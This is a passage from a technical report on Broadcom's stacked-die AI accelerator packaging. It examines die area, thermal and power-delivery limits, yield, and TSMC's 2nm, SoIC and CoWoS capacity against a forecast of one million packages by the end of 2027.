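Even without any memory, 6,000 mm² of dies would not fit in a single layer on 4,719 mm². A real package also needs gaps between its parts, so nearly all of the compute silicon would have to be stacked. Benson says stacking can provide up to double the processing area in a package of the same size. Double is the maximum for two layers, and a design reaches it only if both dies are full of processing circuits. A lower die full of SRAM increases processing area indirectly, by freeing space on the upper die.

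Stacking also allows a smaller interposer and package for the same amount of silicon. Broadcom expects this to reduce cost and warping, which happens because the materials in a package expand by different amounts when heated. Bonding adds cost, however, so whether the chip is cheaper overall depends on how many of the bonded stacks work.

Larger interposers will weaken the case for stacking dies to save area. Laid flat, 6,000 mm² of logic and 12 HBM stacks would need about 8.5 reticles. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap* reports that TSMC's earlier plans topped out at 9.5 reticles. TSMC (2026) now intends to produce a 14-reticle version in 2028, with room for about ten large compute dies and 20 HBM stacks. But the size in volume production in August 2026 was still 5.5 reticles, according to TrendForce's *TSMC’s 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026), so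 interposer space is still scarce for chips that have to ship by the end of 2027. Designers of later chips will have more choice, and their main reason to stack dies will be the short distance between them.

### From memory to the network

The benefit of that short distance depends on where the data is going. In a typical 3.5D package, a number stored in HBM might take this route:

1. It travels down through the HBM stack and across the interposer to the processor.
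2. It enters the lower die from below, through a TSV, and reaches the HBM interface.
3. The lower die keeps it in SRAM until a compute core needs it.
4. It crosses a copper joint into the upper die, where the core uses it in a calculation.
5. The result returns to the lower die and crosses the interposer to an I/O die.
6. The I/O die converts it to a fast serial signal and sends it through the substrate and circuit board to the network.

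Stacking shortens the fourth step and the start of the fifth. In a flat package with its SRAM on a separate die, data would have to cross the interposer to reach the compute core. But side-by-side links have improved. Ahmad and colleagues report 0.36 picojoules per bit for a new TSMC link and 0.33 for one from Microsoft. Those figures are about seven times the upper limit of 0.05 picojoules per bit that Synopsys specifies for its hybrid-bonded link. TSMC gives a fivefold gain in energy efficiency for its own stacking. Broadcom's tenfold figure may still be right for the links it was considering in 2024, but it looks high compared with the best side-by-side links of 2026.

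Connection density improves much more than energy use. *TSMC Technology Symposium 2026 Overview* (Nenni, 2026) reports up to 56 times as many connections in a given area as with conventional 2.5D packaging. Replacing solder bumps 45 µm apart with hybrid bonds 6 µm apart gives this gain. Monaka's connections are farther apart, so its gain is smaller.

Intel has measured the effect of stacking in a working test chip, with arithmetic units on the upper die and processor cores on the lower one. A grid of data routes runs through both dies, and bonds 9 µm apart connect its two levels. Compared with a flat grid, the 3D version had lower latency and almost 40% higher throughput. Crossing between the dies had a negligible effect on energy efficiency. Just under half of the pads carried data and nearly a quarter carried power. Although the chip is not a Broadcom design, it is better evidence than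 a specification that a processor can extend across two dies with little penalty for crossing between them.

Stacking doesn't shorten the path from HBM compared with a flat package, and the signal now also has to pass through a TSV. Designers usually place HBM and network connections along the die's edges. On Maia 200, HBM interfaces cover the two long sides and links to other chips fill the short ones. Bonding a second die on top doubles the silicon but leaves the perimeter unchanged, so HBM and network links still have to share the same limited edge space.

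The energy saved depends heavily on how often the processor reuses data. When it uses a number from HBM only once, fetching that number takes most of the energy. The short vertical path to the SRAM matters far more when the processor keeps the number there and uses it a hundred times. *MemExplorer* suggests using stacked SRAM for a language model's KV cache, the stored results from earlier text that the model consults for each new word. But SRAM holds too little data to replace HBM. A lower die at the reticle limit, filled entirely with SRAM at about 35 megabits per mm², would hold only about 3.7 gigabytes, compared with 36 gigabytes in one of Samsung's HBM4 stacks.

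The last step, sending data out to the network, uses the most energy per bit. Stacking can make that step less frequent, though it does not reduce the energy per bit. ServeTheHome, a website about server hardware, points out in its account of the 2024 launch that a larger package keeps more of the work inside, so a cluster needs fewer external links for the same performance. Optical parts inside the package would reduce the energy used per bit. TSMC expects its version to use half the power of a plug-in optical module on the circuit board.

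Dividing a processor into more dies takes extra area and power, because every boundary between dies needs extra circuits. AMD cut the number of I/O dies in its MI355X accelerator from four to two, which freed area and power for computing.

### The six designs in Broadcom's slides

Broadcom showed six customer designs in December 2024 and gave specifications for four of them. The last column below is this report's calculation of the most silicon each design could contain if every lower die and I/O die were at the reticle limit and the upper dies exactly covered the lower ones.

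| Design | 3D stacks | I/O dies | Memory | Maximum silicon, excluding HBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One, with three upper dies on one lower die | 1 | 6 HBM3 | about 2,600 mm² |
| 2 | Two | 2 | 8 HBM4, plus LPDDR5 | about 5,100 mm² |
| 3 | Two | 2 | 12 HBM3 | about 5,100 mm² |
| 4 | Four | 1 | DDR, no HBM listed | about 7,700 mm² |
| 5 and 6 | Not given | Not given | Not given | – |

None of the four designs could combine 6,000 mm² of silicon with 12 HBM stacks. The third has the memory but not enough dies, and the fourth has enough dies but no HBM. One of the two unspecified designs may reach both limits, Broadcom may have been describing what the platform allows rather than a chip a customer had ordered, or its total may include silicon in the memory or interposer. The 6,000 mm² figure is a poor guide to the average chip in the forecast of one million, because the lead design has at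 most about 2,600 mm², hardly more than Broadcom's limit for flat packages.

The number of HBM stacks is also an unreliable guide to memory bandwidth. At HBM3's standard rate of 819 gigabytes a second per stack, the third design's 12 stacks supply about 9.8 terabytes a second. The second design's eight HBM4 stacks supply up to 16.4 terabytes a second, about two-thirds more. That design's additional LPDDR5, a low-power memory also used in phones, would add capacity at a much lower speed.

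The fourth design, with DDR memory and PCIe, looks like a server processor and matches what Fujitsu has disclosed about Monaka. The others look like AI accelerators, but Broadcom did not name the customers. The slides are two years old, and customers may have changed the memory in a design or cancelled one since then.

### What eight stacks would add

The packages that Cherney reported in February 2026 would have eight stacks of two dies each, at least twice as many stacks as any of the four specified designs. Each package would contain 16 stacked dies, not counting I/O dies and memory.

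A package with eight stacks of dies may hold no more silicon than one with four. A 5.5-reticle interposer with 12 HBM stacks has 3,400 mm² left, enough for eight two-layer stacks of at most about 425 mm² each, assuming no gaps or I/O dies. Those eight stacks would contain 6,800 mm² of silicon in total, the same as four stacks of dies twice as large. However, smaller dies are less likely to contain a defect, and a designer could sell the same stack in packages of two, four or eight.

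The disadvantage is more traffic between stacks, which has to cross the interposer and doesn't benefit from the bonding. Four stacks in a square have four pairs of neighbours, and data travels at most two hops between them. Eight stacks in two rows have ten pairs, and data travels four hops from one corner to the opposite corner. Software that keeps most of its data within one stack would be affected much less.

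Eight stacks of dies at the reticle limit would contain about 13,700 mm² of silicon, more than five times Broadcom's limit for 2.5D, and would cover about 6,900 mm². They would not fit on a 5.5-reticle interposer even without memory, but they would fit on TSMC's 14-reticle interposer with 20 HBM stacks. TSMC does not plan to produce that size until 2028, so any eight-stack chips that count towards the million will have to use much smaller dies.

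## Getting heat out and power in

A package that fits more silicon into the same area must also shed more heat through that area. A chip turns almost all its electrical power into heat, and in an AI server most of that heat leaves through the top of the package, where a cold plate (a metal block with liquid running through it) carries it away. Power comes from the opposite side, through the interposer. The upper die in a stack is therefore farther from the power supply, and the lower die is farther from the cold plate.

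In a face-to-face stack, the transistors of both dies lie near the bond. Heat from the upper die only has to rise through that die's silicon, but heat from the lower die must first cross both dies' wiring and the bond between them. In a face-to-back stack, it would cross only one set of wiring, so the face-to-face orientation that gives Broadcom its dense connections also makes the lower die harder to cool.

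### How much each layer adds

The temperature difference across a layer is:

ΔT = q × t / k

Here q is the heat flow per unit area, t is the layer's thickness and k is its thermal conductivity. With q in watts per mm², t in µm and k in watts per metre per kelvin (W/mK), the powers of ten cancel, so the result is in °C.

A realistic value for q is 1 W/mm². *Toward Multi-kW Power Delivery Methodologies for Advanced 3D Heterogeneous Integration* (Yue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts today's most advanced dies at about 700 watts and 1 W/mm². *DeepStack* (2026), a study of AI chips with stacked memory, reports that Nvidia's Vera Rubin processor sustains at least 1.34 W/mm² in production. At 1 W/mm², 50 µm of silicon adds about 0.4°C, while 10 µm of wiring and insulator adds 6.7°C, about 17 times as much, assuming a thermal conductivity of 1.5 W/mK.

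Measurements broadly support these inputs. Guo, He and colleagues (2026) polished down through a real face-to-face stack and used lasers to measure how well each layer conducted heat (*Resolving the "Thermal Labyrinth" inside 3D-IC Stacks*). They found 127 W/mK for the silicon and only 1 to 3 W/mK for the thin wiring layers. The thickness is also reasonable, since *Mechanistic Insight into BEOL Thermal Transport via Optical Metrology and Multiphysics Simulation* (2025) reports that a die's wiring can exceed 10 µm. But the thick wires near the bond conduct heat much better than the thin ones near the transistors, so 1.5 W/mK is probably too low for the wiring as a whole.

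The bond itself raises the temperature only slightly. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Thermal and Acoustic Measurements of Hybrid Bonding Stacks*, measured a bond layer about 1 µm thick. Based on its copper content, its two halves should have had conductivities of about 20 and 100 W/mK, but the measured values ranged from 1.1 to 4.3 W/mK. Even at these lower conductivities, a layer this thin adds less than 1°C. A layer of solder microbumps would add about 3°C, using the values in a 2025 model from imec.

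| Layer | Thickness | Conductivity (W/mK) | Rise at 1 W/mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon of a thinned die | 50 µm, assumed | 127, measured | 0.4°C |
| Wiring of one die, illustrative value | 10 µm, assumed | 1.5, assumed | 6.7°C |
| Wiring of one die, measured range for thin layers | 10 µm, assumed | 1 to 3 | 3.3 to 10°C |
| Hybrid bond | 1 µm, measured | 1.1 to 4.3, measured | 0.4 to 0.7°C |
| Solder microbumps, for comparison | 10 µm, imec's model | 3.5, imec's model | 2.9°C |

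A chip's wiring layers conduct heat poorly, even though the wires are made of copper, an excellent conductor. In *Predictive Structure-to-Thermal Conductivity Modeling Framework for BEOL Interconnect Stacks*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured thermal conductivities near 1 W/mK in the five lowest wiring layers of a 22nm chip. They attribute this mainly to the large number of boundaries between copper and insulator, each of which impedes heat. In very narrow wires, adding copper can lower the conductivity further because it adds more boundaries.

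### Two dies under one cooler

Now suppose that both dies produce 1 W/mm². Heat from the lower one crosses two sets of wiring and a bond, which makes its transistors about 14°C hotter than the upper die's. Twice as much heat also has to pass through everything above the upper die's transistors. If the coolant arrives at 40°C, and a flat die at 1 W/mm² runs 40°C hotter than the coolant (both assumed figures), the temperatures are:

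- Flat die: 40 + 40 = 80°C
- Upper die of the stack: 40 + 80 = 120°C
- Lower die of the stack: 120 + 14 = 134°C

In this example, doubling the load on the cooler adds 40°C and the layers inside the stack add 14°C. If each die used only 0.5 W/mm², the upper die would be back at 80°C and the lower one would run at about 87°C. Splitting a fixed amount of power between two layers therefore raises the temperature fairly little, but using the second layer to double the power causes problems.

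*Tasa* (2025), a study of processors with memory stacked on them, found the same pattern. Its simulation had only 1 to 2°C between neighbouring dies, but the stack as a whole ran hotter than a flat design. (The paper gives the processor's peak as 361.79°C, which is almost certainly in kelvin and would be about 89°C.)

Hot transistors also leak more current, which produces still more heat. The usual remedy is to lower the clock speed, which reduces both power use and performance.

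### What the thermal studies modelled

Most published studies of stacked AI chips put memory on logic, so they are a poor match for an accelerator with arithmetic circuits in both layers. *A Review of Multiscale Thermal Modeling in Heterogeneous 3D ICs* (Barua, Udoy and Aziz, 2026) explains that memory usually produces much less heat than the processor but tolerates less of it. When both dies hold logic, the main danger is a hot spot in one directly above a hot spot in the other.

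*From Buffers to Registers* (2026), a logic-on-logic study, proposes four stacked arrays of arithmetic units, each using about 3.3 watts at 0.41 W/mm², and estimates that the temperature would rise only 2.8°C inside the stack. That is encouraging, but the whole design uses 13 watts, a tiny fraction of a large accelerator's power, and the estimate comes from a very simple model. The paper puts the chip's temperature at about 83°C, although its stated air temperature and package resistance give only about 61°C.

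Imec reported much worse results for memory stacked on logic at the International Electron Devices Meeting in December 2025. Its researchers simulated a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip Nvidia sells for AI, with four HBM stacks directly on top. Silicon Semiconductor's *Imec mitigates thermal bottleneck in 3D HBM-on-GPU architectures* (2025) reports a peak of 141.7°C, compared with 69.1°C when the memory sat beside the processor under the same cooling. Measures including merging memory dies, cooling the package from both sides and slowing the processor together brought the stacked design's peak down to 70.8°C. Halving the clock speed took the peak from 120°C to below 100°C and made AI training steps 28% slower.

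The 141.7°C figure does not apply to Broadcom's stacks. In imec's model, heat from the processor had to cross a layer of solder bumps and the twelve memory dies in each stack. Broadcom places HBM beside the processor and has only one die between the lower transistors and the cooler.

*Beyond HBM-on-GPU* (Chen, Lofrano and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from imec, contains a more relevant comparison. Turning the memory dies on edge and putting slabs of silicon between them to carry heat upwards cut the peak temperature from 121.7°C to 103.4°C with the same memory capacity. In a denser version with copper slabs, bonding an extra die of memory controllers and data routes face to face with the processor raised the peak from 118.7°C to 122.6°C.

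So one extra die in the heat's path added about 4°C, less than the 14°C in the example above. The lower figure is plausible if imec's wiring conducts heat better than the assumed 1.5 W/mK, or if some of the heat escapes downwards. But imec simulated memory on logic, with a controller die in between, and the result gives little idea of what would happen if that die used as much power as the processor.

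### Keeping hot circuits apart and near the cooler

The simplest precaution is to put the hottest die on top. AMD's earlier desktop processors with extra cache had it above the cores, between them and the cooler. For the Ryzen 7 9800X3D, AMD moved the cache underneath, as HotHardware's *AMD Ryzen 7 9800X3D Unveiled With A 3D V-Cache Tweak* describes. Chips and Cheese's *AMD’s 9800X3D* reports that this reduced the processor's thermal resistance "quite a bit", and that the chip held its base clock of 4.7 GHz under a heavy load at 95°C. Broadcom's usual arrangement, with SRAM and interfaces below the compute cores, has the same advantage.

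Where both dies must hold hot circuits, designers can stagger them so that a busy block sits above a quiet one. Barua and colleagues cite an analysis of a commercial processor redesigned as a face-to-face stack. Simply folding the processor in two made the heat problem worse, but dividing it with temperature in mind greatly reduced this effect. Staggering also limits the layout. Two blocks that exchange a lot of data ideally sit one directly above the other, but if both run hot, designers have to separate them.

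Materials that conduct heat better help up to a point. In Guo and colleagues' simulation, replacing the silicon with silicon carbide or diamond lowered the temperature of a small hot spot because heat spread sideways more easily. Diamond conducts heat far better than silicon carbide but provided relatively little extra cooling, since the heat still had to get through the wiring and bonding layers.

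### Bringing the coolant closer

A better cooler may help more than any change inside the stack, because the doubled heat flow is the larger part of the problem. A conventional package has a metal lid, with heat-conducting paste or metal filling the gaps between surfaces. Removing the lid removes one barrier to heat. TSMC has gone further by forming tiny pillars on the back of the dies and running water between them.

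Ahmad and colleagues describe tests from the 2026 Electronic Components and Technology Conference (ECTC) in which TSMC used a package with four dummy processor dies and eight memory stacks. The heaters covered roughly 1,400 mm², about half of the 3.3-reticle interposer. Dividing the total heat by that area gives an approximate limit for each method, assuming all the heat came from the processor dies.

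| Cooling method | Water flow (litres a minute) | Heat removed | Heat per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold plate on a lidded package | 1 to 2 | 1.9 to 2.3 kW | 1.3 to 1.6 W |
| Cold plate without a lid | 1 to 2 | 2.5 to 3.0 kW | 1.8 to 2.1 W |
| Pillars in the silicon | 4 | 4.0 kW | 2.8 W |
| Pillars in the silicon | 8 | 5.3 kW | 3.7 W |

By this measure, a cold plate on a package without a lid can just about cool two stacked dies at 1 W/mm² each. Two dies as power-dense as Vera Rubin would together produce about 2.7 W/mm² and would need something like the pillars. Increasing the water flow beyond four litres a minute hardly improves the cold plates, because the material between the chip and the plate becomes the bottleneck.

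Microsoft tested a similar idea by etching straight channels into the silicon of a working Nvidia GH200 chip, which cut the thermal resistance between the processor and the incoming coolant by 51 to 60%. Over six months, Microsoft recorded only nine possible clogging events in about 4,370 observations, and no measurable erosion of the silicon.

Neither company tested one processor die stacked on another. In a two-die stack, the coolant would touch only the back of the upper die, so the lower die's heat would still have to cross the wiring and the bond. In the earlier example, halving the cooler's share of the temperature rise would bring the lower die from 134°C to 94°C, with the inner layers still contributing 14°C. Researchers are also working on cooling channels between the dies, but these would have to share the space with the copper connections, which are the reason for stacking the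 dies.

### Feeding the upper die

The upper die, which is nearest the cooler, has the longest power route. Current enters the back of the lower die, rises through its TSVs and wiring, and crosses the copper pads into the upper die's wiring. The currents are large because transistors run at a low voltage. At 0.8 volts, a 400-watt die draws 500 amperes.

Every conductor on the route has some resistance, R. A current I loses voltage equal to I × R and wastes power equal to I² × R as heat. If too much voltage disappears, circuits slow down or make errors. An illustration with imec's reference via, 5 µm wide and 50 µm deep, shows how much the TSVs themselves contribute. Suppose that a 400 mm² upper die has 10,000 vias for supply and another 10,000 for the return current:

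- Resistance of one copper via: about 43 milliohms
- Current in each via: 500 A / 10,000 = 50 milliamperes
- Voltage lost up and back: about 4.3 millivolts, or 0.5% of 0.8 volts
- Power lost: about 2.2 watts
- Area used, allowing each via a 15 µm square: 4.5 mm², or about 1% of the lower die

These losses are small. *Emerging Vertical Power Delivery in AI Data Centers* (2026) likewise reports that feeding the upper dies through TSVs in Intel's Foveros stacks raises power loss slightly. But the lower die also needs vias for its own current and for outside signals, and *ZettaLith* (2025), a design study for a very large AI system, limits the share of a die that vias may occupy.

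The thin wiring is a more serious obstacle than the vias. *Opportunities and Challenges for 3D Systems and Their Design* (2025) explains that a die's wiring cannot carry high power sideways, so the power connections must form a regular, closely spaced grid. In the illustration, 10,000 supply vias spread evenly over the die would be 0.2 mm apart. The lower die's layout therefore has to leave room for vias everywhere, including in the middle of its SRAM.

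An AI chip can go from nearly idle to full load almost at once, and its supply voltage sags until the regulator responds. Because the two dies share part of the supply route, a surge in demand from one can disturb the other. Capacitors close to the transistors supply current during the surge, and the dies can share them.

Another remedy is to bring power into the package at a higher voltage and convert it near the die. Raising the voltage from 0.8 to 1.8 volts cuts the current by more than half and the resistive loss by 80% over the same conductors. The "cardinal rule" of power delivery, according to Yue and colleagues, is to place the regulator as close as possible to the circuits it feeds. But a regulator loses some power as heat, and putting it inside the package adds that heat to a stack that is already hard to cool.

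### Backside power

Newer manufacturing processes, such as TSMC's A16, can also deliver power through the back of a die, directly to its transistors, leaving the wiring on the front free for signals. The VLSI Symposium's *2026 VLSI Technical Tipsheet* (2026) says that A16 is faster and up to 10% denser than N2P, a version of TSMC's 2nm process.

Backside power delivery suits the lower die of a face-to-face stack, whose back already faces the interposer. It helps the upper die much less, because that die's back faces the cooler. But Broadcom's customers often make the lower die on an older process, which may not offer backside power.

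Backside power can also make hot spots worse. *Thermal Implications of Non-Uniform Power* (Chen, Di Todaro and colleagues, 2025) simulated a memory-on-logic server processor, with a cache die bonded face to face on top of the cores and the cores on the side away from the main cooler. With each core's power spread evenly, the version with backside power ran cooler than the version without it, because it had one less layer of wiring between the dies, but it ran hotter with a realistic power map at 5 µm resolution.

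The reversal happened because backside power replaces the thin silicon under the transistors with a layer that conducts heat about half as well. Heat from a busy circuit then spreads sideways less easily before moving up. The result also shows that simple calculations like those above, which assume even heating, can miss the hottest point on a die.

### What Broadcom has disclosed

Broadcom does not appear to have published an operating temperature, thermal resistance or maximum power for any of its stacks. Its launch material covers signal density, interface power and package size. The promised tenfold cut in interface power would reduce a chip's total heat only slightly.

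The arrangement of the dies is therefore the best available guide to how hard a stacked chip is to cool. Fujitsu's Monaka is one of the easier cases because it has cache in one layer and cores in the other, and cache normally produces much less heat per mm² than arithmetic circuits. An accelerator whose lower die contains HBM interfaces and fast network links would be harder to cool, and one with compute cores in both dies would be harder still.

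At the upper end, Broadcom's largest advertised package has 6,000 mm² of silicon. If all of it ran at 1 W/mm², the package would use 6 kW and draw 7,500 amperes at 0.8 volts. The heat would average about 1.8 W/mm² over the 3,400 mm² available on the interposer. A cold plate could remove that much with no lid between it and the chips, but with little margin. A real design would probably use less power, because much of the silicon would be SRAM.

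Heat is likely to affect the chips' performance more than the number sold. A customer whose stack runs too hot can lower its clock speed and still ship it. A thermal fault that forces a new layout would be more damaging to the forecast of one million chips, because there is little time before the end of 2027 to redesign a chip, remake it and bring it to volume production.

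## Yield, wafers and packaging capacity

To sell a million packages by the end of 2027, Broadcom needs several million working dies. TSMC must bond those dies in pairs and mount them on interposers and substrates, next to HBM in most designs. A million packages would take only a small share of TSMC's capacity for each step, but its customers together want more capacity than it has.

### How yield depends on die size

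Foundries lose many dies to tiny random defects, such as a particle that spoils part of the pattern during printing. If defects fall on a wafer at random, and one is enough to ruin a die, the share of dies that work is:

Y = e^(−A·D)

Here A is the die's area in cm², D is the average number of defects per cm², and e is about 2.718. A·D is the average number of defects per die, and the formula gives the probability that a die has none. Suppose D is 0.1, an assumed value for a process that the foundry has had time to refine:

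- 400 mm² die: e^(−4 × 0.1) = 67%
- 800 mm² die: e^(−8 × 0.1) = 45%

Doubling a die's area squares its yield, so if 67% of 400 mm² dies work, about 45% of 800 mm² dies will (0.67 × 0.67 = 0.45). If a foundry bonds two 400 mm² dies without testing them, the pair also works 45% of the time, because both dies must be free of defects. Splitting a large die in two and stacking the halves therefore doesn't improve yield unless the foundry tests the dies first and bonds only the good ones.

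The formula somewhat underestimates yield. Real defects tend to cluster, so several may land on one die and leave its neighbours clean. Designers also usually include extra SRAM rows that can replace faulty ones, and an accelerator can be sold with a few defective cores switched off.

### Testing before bonding

The foundry tests dies while they are still part of the wafer. A machine lowers a card of fine probes onto each die's contacts, supplies power, and runs test patterns through built-in test circuits. A die that passes is a "known good die". The bonding machine can then attach known good dies to only the working positions on the bottom wafer.

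A 300 mm wafer holds about 143 dies of 400 mm², allowing for the incomplete ones at its edge, and about 96 of them work at the assumed defect density. Two wafers can therefore produce:

- 96 working stacks, if the foundry tests the dies and pairs only the good ones
- 64 working stacks, if it pairs them without testing
- 58 working dies of 800 mm², if it doesn't stack them at all

Each of these products contains 800 mm² of silicon. Testing raises the output of stacks by half, assuming every bond works.

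Hybrid bonding makes testing harder. Pads 9 µm apart are too close together for ordinary probes, and a probe leaves scratches and debris that can spoil the surface for bonding. One solution is to add larger pads just for testing and probe them before the foundry applies the final bonding layer.

Each die in a stack is also only part of a processor. If the upper die holds the compute cores and the lower die holds the cache, testing either one before bonding requires circuits that imitate the other. Probes often cannot deliver the hundreds of amperes that a large die draws at full load, so some faults appear only in the finished package. If 2% of the dies that pass testing are bad, about 4% of two-die stacks will fail even with perfect bonding.

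A bad hybrid bond wastes two good dies because the bond is permanent, whereas a factory can sometimes remove a soldered die by melting the solder. The foundry loses everything it spent on making and testing both dies.

One faulty stack in a finished package can also waste the good stacks beside it and all the HBM, so testing each stack again before it goes onto the interposer reduces the loss. This matters most for the eight-stack packages that Cherney described. If 95% of bonds succeed and nobody tests the stacks before assembly, only 66% of those packages will have eight good stacks. If 99% succeed, about 8% of the packages will still fail.

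TSMC does not appear to have published a yield for SoIC bonding. The high yields that have been published are for interposer packaging, a later step. Chen (2026) puts that yield above 98% in *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands*, an article in the Taiwanese trade paper DigiTimes, and TrendForce has reported more than 99% for the 5.5-reticle size. AMD's processors with bonded cache are good evidence that SoIC bonding works in volume, but their cache dies are much smaller than the dies in a large accelerator.

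### The wafer count

Suppose that each of the million packages has four compute dies of 400 mm², arranged as two stacks of two:

- Working dies needed: 4 × 1,000,000 = 4,000,000
- Working dies per wafer: about 96
- Wafers needed: 4,000,000 / 96 = about 42,000

That total excludes bonding losses. If 95% of bonds and 98% of assembled packages work, and the foundry tests each stack before assembly, the total rises to about 45,000.

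Defect density has a much larger effect on the total, as the next table shows for the same four million dies.

| Defects per cm² | Yield of a 400 mm² die | Working dies per wafer | Wafers needed, before bonding losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 82% | 117 | 34,000 |
| 0.1 | 67% | 96 | 42,000 |
| 0.2 | 45% | 64 | 62,000 |
| 0.35 | 25% | 35 | 113,000 |

The last row may be close to TSMC's 2nm process during trial production. Taiwan News reported a yield of nearly 70% but gave no die size. A die of about 100 mm², roughly the size of a phone processor, would imply about 0.36 defects per cm².

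The process has had time to improve since then. *BofA*, a summary of Bank of America's analysis of TSMC (Equity research, 2026), reports that 2nm reached its target defect density two quarters earlier in development than 3nm did. It does not give the target, so 0.1 remains an assumption.

Some of these wafers can be made on processes older than 2nm. If every stack pairs a 2nm die with an older one, as Monaka does, the million packages need about 21,000 wafers of each kind. Older capacity may also be limited. According to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*, TSMC is converting some of its 5nm production to 3nm, which is fairly cheap because 3nm reuses 85 to 90% of the tools.

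### TSMC's 2nm output

TSMC publishes growth rates but not its monthly capacity for each process, so the absolute numbers come from analysts and the press. Tom's Hardware estimates that 2nm capacity will reach about 90,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. It based this on old reports of about 60,000 a month in the first year of 3nm and TSMC's expectation that 2nm will exceed that level by 45%.

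Two Taiwanese newspapers have published higher figures. TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Wafer Starts to Hit 180K by Early 4Q26* (2026) cites an Economic Daily News figure of nearly 100,000 a month by the end of the year. TrendForce also cites a Liberty Times estimate of 140,000, which looks like an outlier.

42,000 wafers is less than half of one month's output at 90,000 to 100,000 wafers a month. TSMC also expects its combined 2nm and A16 capacity to grow 70% a year from 2026 to 2028, TrendForce reported from the company's technology symposium in May.

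Apple, AMD, MediaTek and Qualcomm are all large 2nm customers, and Taiwan News reported that orders had already filled 2nm capacity for 2026. Chen (2026) found in September that 2nm was still in short supply and that Nvidia and Apple dominated the allocation of TSMC's advanced processes and packaging. Natarajan Ramachandran, a product marketing director at Broadcom, told Reuters in March that he would have called TSMC's capacity "unlimited" a few years earlier, but that it had become a bottleneck (TrendForce, 2026).

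Capacity added late in 2027 would do little to help meet that year's deadline. A wafer on an advanced process goes through thousands of steps and typically spends several months in the factory before bonding, assembly and testing. Silicon for a package that ships in December 2027 would probably have to start production by the middle of that year.

### SoIC capacity

Estimates of TSMC's SoIC capacity vary more, partly because the business is small and growing quickly. Supply-chain sources cited by TrendForce expected 10,000 to 15,000 wafers a month by 2026, with further expansion for Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD from 2027. Tom's Hardware, citing DigiTimes, reports nearly 10,000 a month at TSMC's Zhunan site and perhaps 12,000 more at a new plant in Chiayi. Bank of America forecasts 20,000 a month in the last quarter of 2026, close to the DigiTimes total, rising to 35,000 a year later and 50,000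 by the end of 2028.

If capacity grows steadily between the first two of Bank of America's figures, TSMC could process about 330,000 SoIC wafers in 2027. The million packages in the example contain two million stacks. At 96 good positions per bottom wafer, they would need about 21,000 bottom wafers, or 6% of that capacity. None of these estimates specifies whether a bonded pair counts as one wafer or two. If it counts as two, the share is about 13%.

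Bank of America also expects TSMC to have spare SoIC capacity. It estimates that use of the lines approached 100% in mid-2026, but forecasts 40 to 60% through 2028, excluding optical components. If that forecast is right and Broadcom can get the dies, it should be able to get them bonded.

Some of this capacity may not be built. The brokerage KGI reported in March that TSMC would probably use part of a Chiayi plant originally meant for SoIC to make CoWoS instead (*Further upside for CoWoS capacity expansion*, 2026). The investors cited by TrendForce estimate that adding 10,000 wafers of monthly SoIC capacity costs $6.8 billion to $7.0 billion, considerably more than for CoWoS. At that price, the growth that Bank of America forecasts for 2027 would cost about $10 billion, so TSMC has good reason to wait for firm orders.

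### CoWoS capacity

Interposers take up far more wafer area per package than dies do. A square interposer at the 5.5-reticle limit is about 69 mm a side, and about ten fit on a wafer, so a million packages would need about 100,000 CoWoS wafers. Two stacks of 400 mm² dies could use a smaller interposer, even with eight HBM stacks. At 3.3 reticles, about 17 interposers fit on a wafer, and a million packages would need about 59,000 wafers.

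Analysts agree on the direction of CoWoS capacity but keep raising the numbers:

- For 2026, TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) cites Economic Daily News for 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month.
- Mizuho Securities raised its own 2026 forecast from 120,000 to 140,000, according to TechNews' *對手看不到車尾燈！外資瑞穗證券上修台積電先進製程與先進封裝產能* (2026).
- For the end of 2027, KGI forecast 170,000 in March, up from 155,000.
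- Bank of America's figure for the last quarter of 2027 is 180,000.
- Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, reports market talk of at least 200,000.

Bank of America forecasts that capacity will rise from 120,000 to 180,000 wafers a month over 2027, or about 1.8 million wafers for the year if the rise is steady. That total is close to the "2 million units" by 2027 that TrendForce attributes to analysts in Commercial Times, if "units" means wafers a year.

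The table compares the example with these estimates. It leaves out bonding and packaging losses, and the 2nm row assumes that every compute die is 2nm and that capacity stays at 100,000 wafers a month.

| Step | Wafers for a million packages | Estimated capacity in 2027 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nm dies | 42,000 | 1.2 million | 3.5% |
| SoIC bonding | 21,000 | 330,000 | 6% |
| CoWoS assembly | 59,000 to 100,000 | 1.8 million | 3 to 6% |

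CoWoS packaging capacity is probably the tightest of the three constraints. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS and HBM supply by value in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. Packaging and memory were therefore the main limits on AI chips that year.

The shortage had eased only partly by mid-2026. Economic Daily News put the gap between CoWoS supply and demand at about 20% in June and expected it to narrow to 10% by the end of the year. A month later TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, still described capacity as "extremely tight", according to Wang (2026), in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*. (OSATs are independent companies that package and test chips.)

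KGI expects most of the 2027 capacity expansion to come in the second half of the year. Chen reports that packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive, and that in July TSMC had not yet finalized its orders with equipment makers. Equipment ordered that month would arrive between February and April 2027 at the earliest, and TSMC would still have to install and qualify it.

KGI forecast that Nvidia and Broadcom could each receive another 100,000 CoWoS wafers in 2027, enough for a million packages even at 5.5 reticles each. But KGI attributes the increase to demand for Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs (Tensor Processing Units, the AI accelerators that Broadcom helps Google make), and a TPU doesn't necessarily contain stacked compute dies. Broadcom's stacked products must compete for packaging with its own best-selling chips as well as with Nvidia's.

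### Broadcom's wafers, memory and substrates

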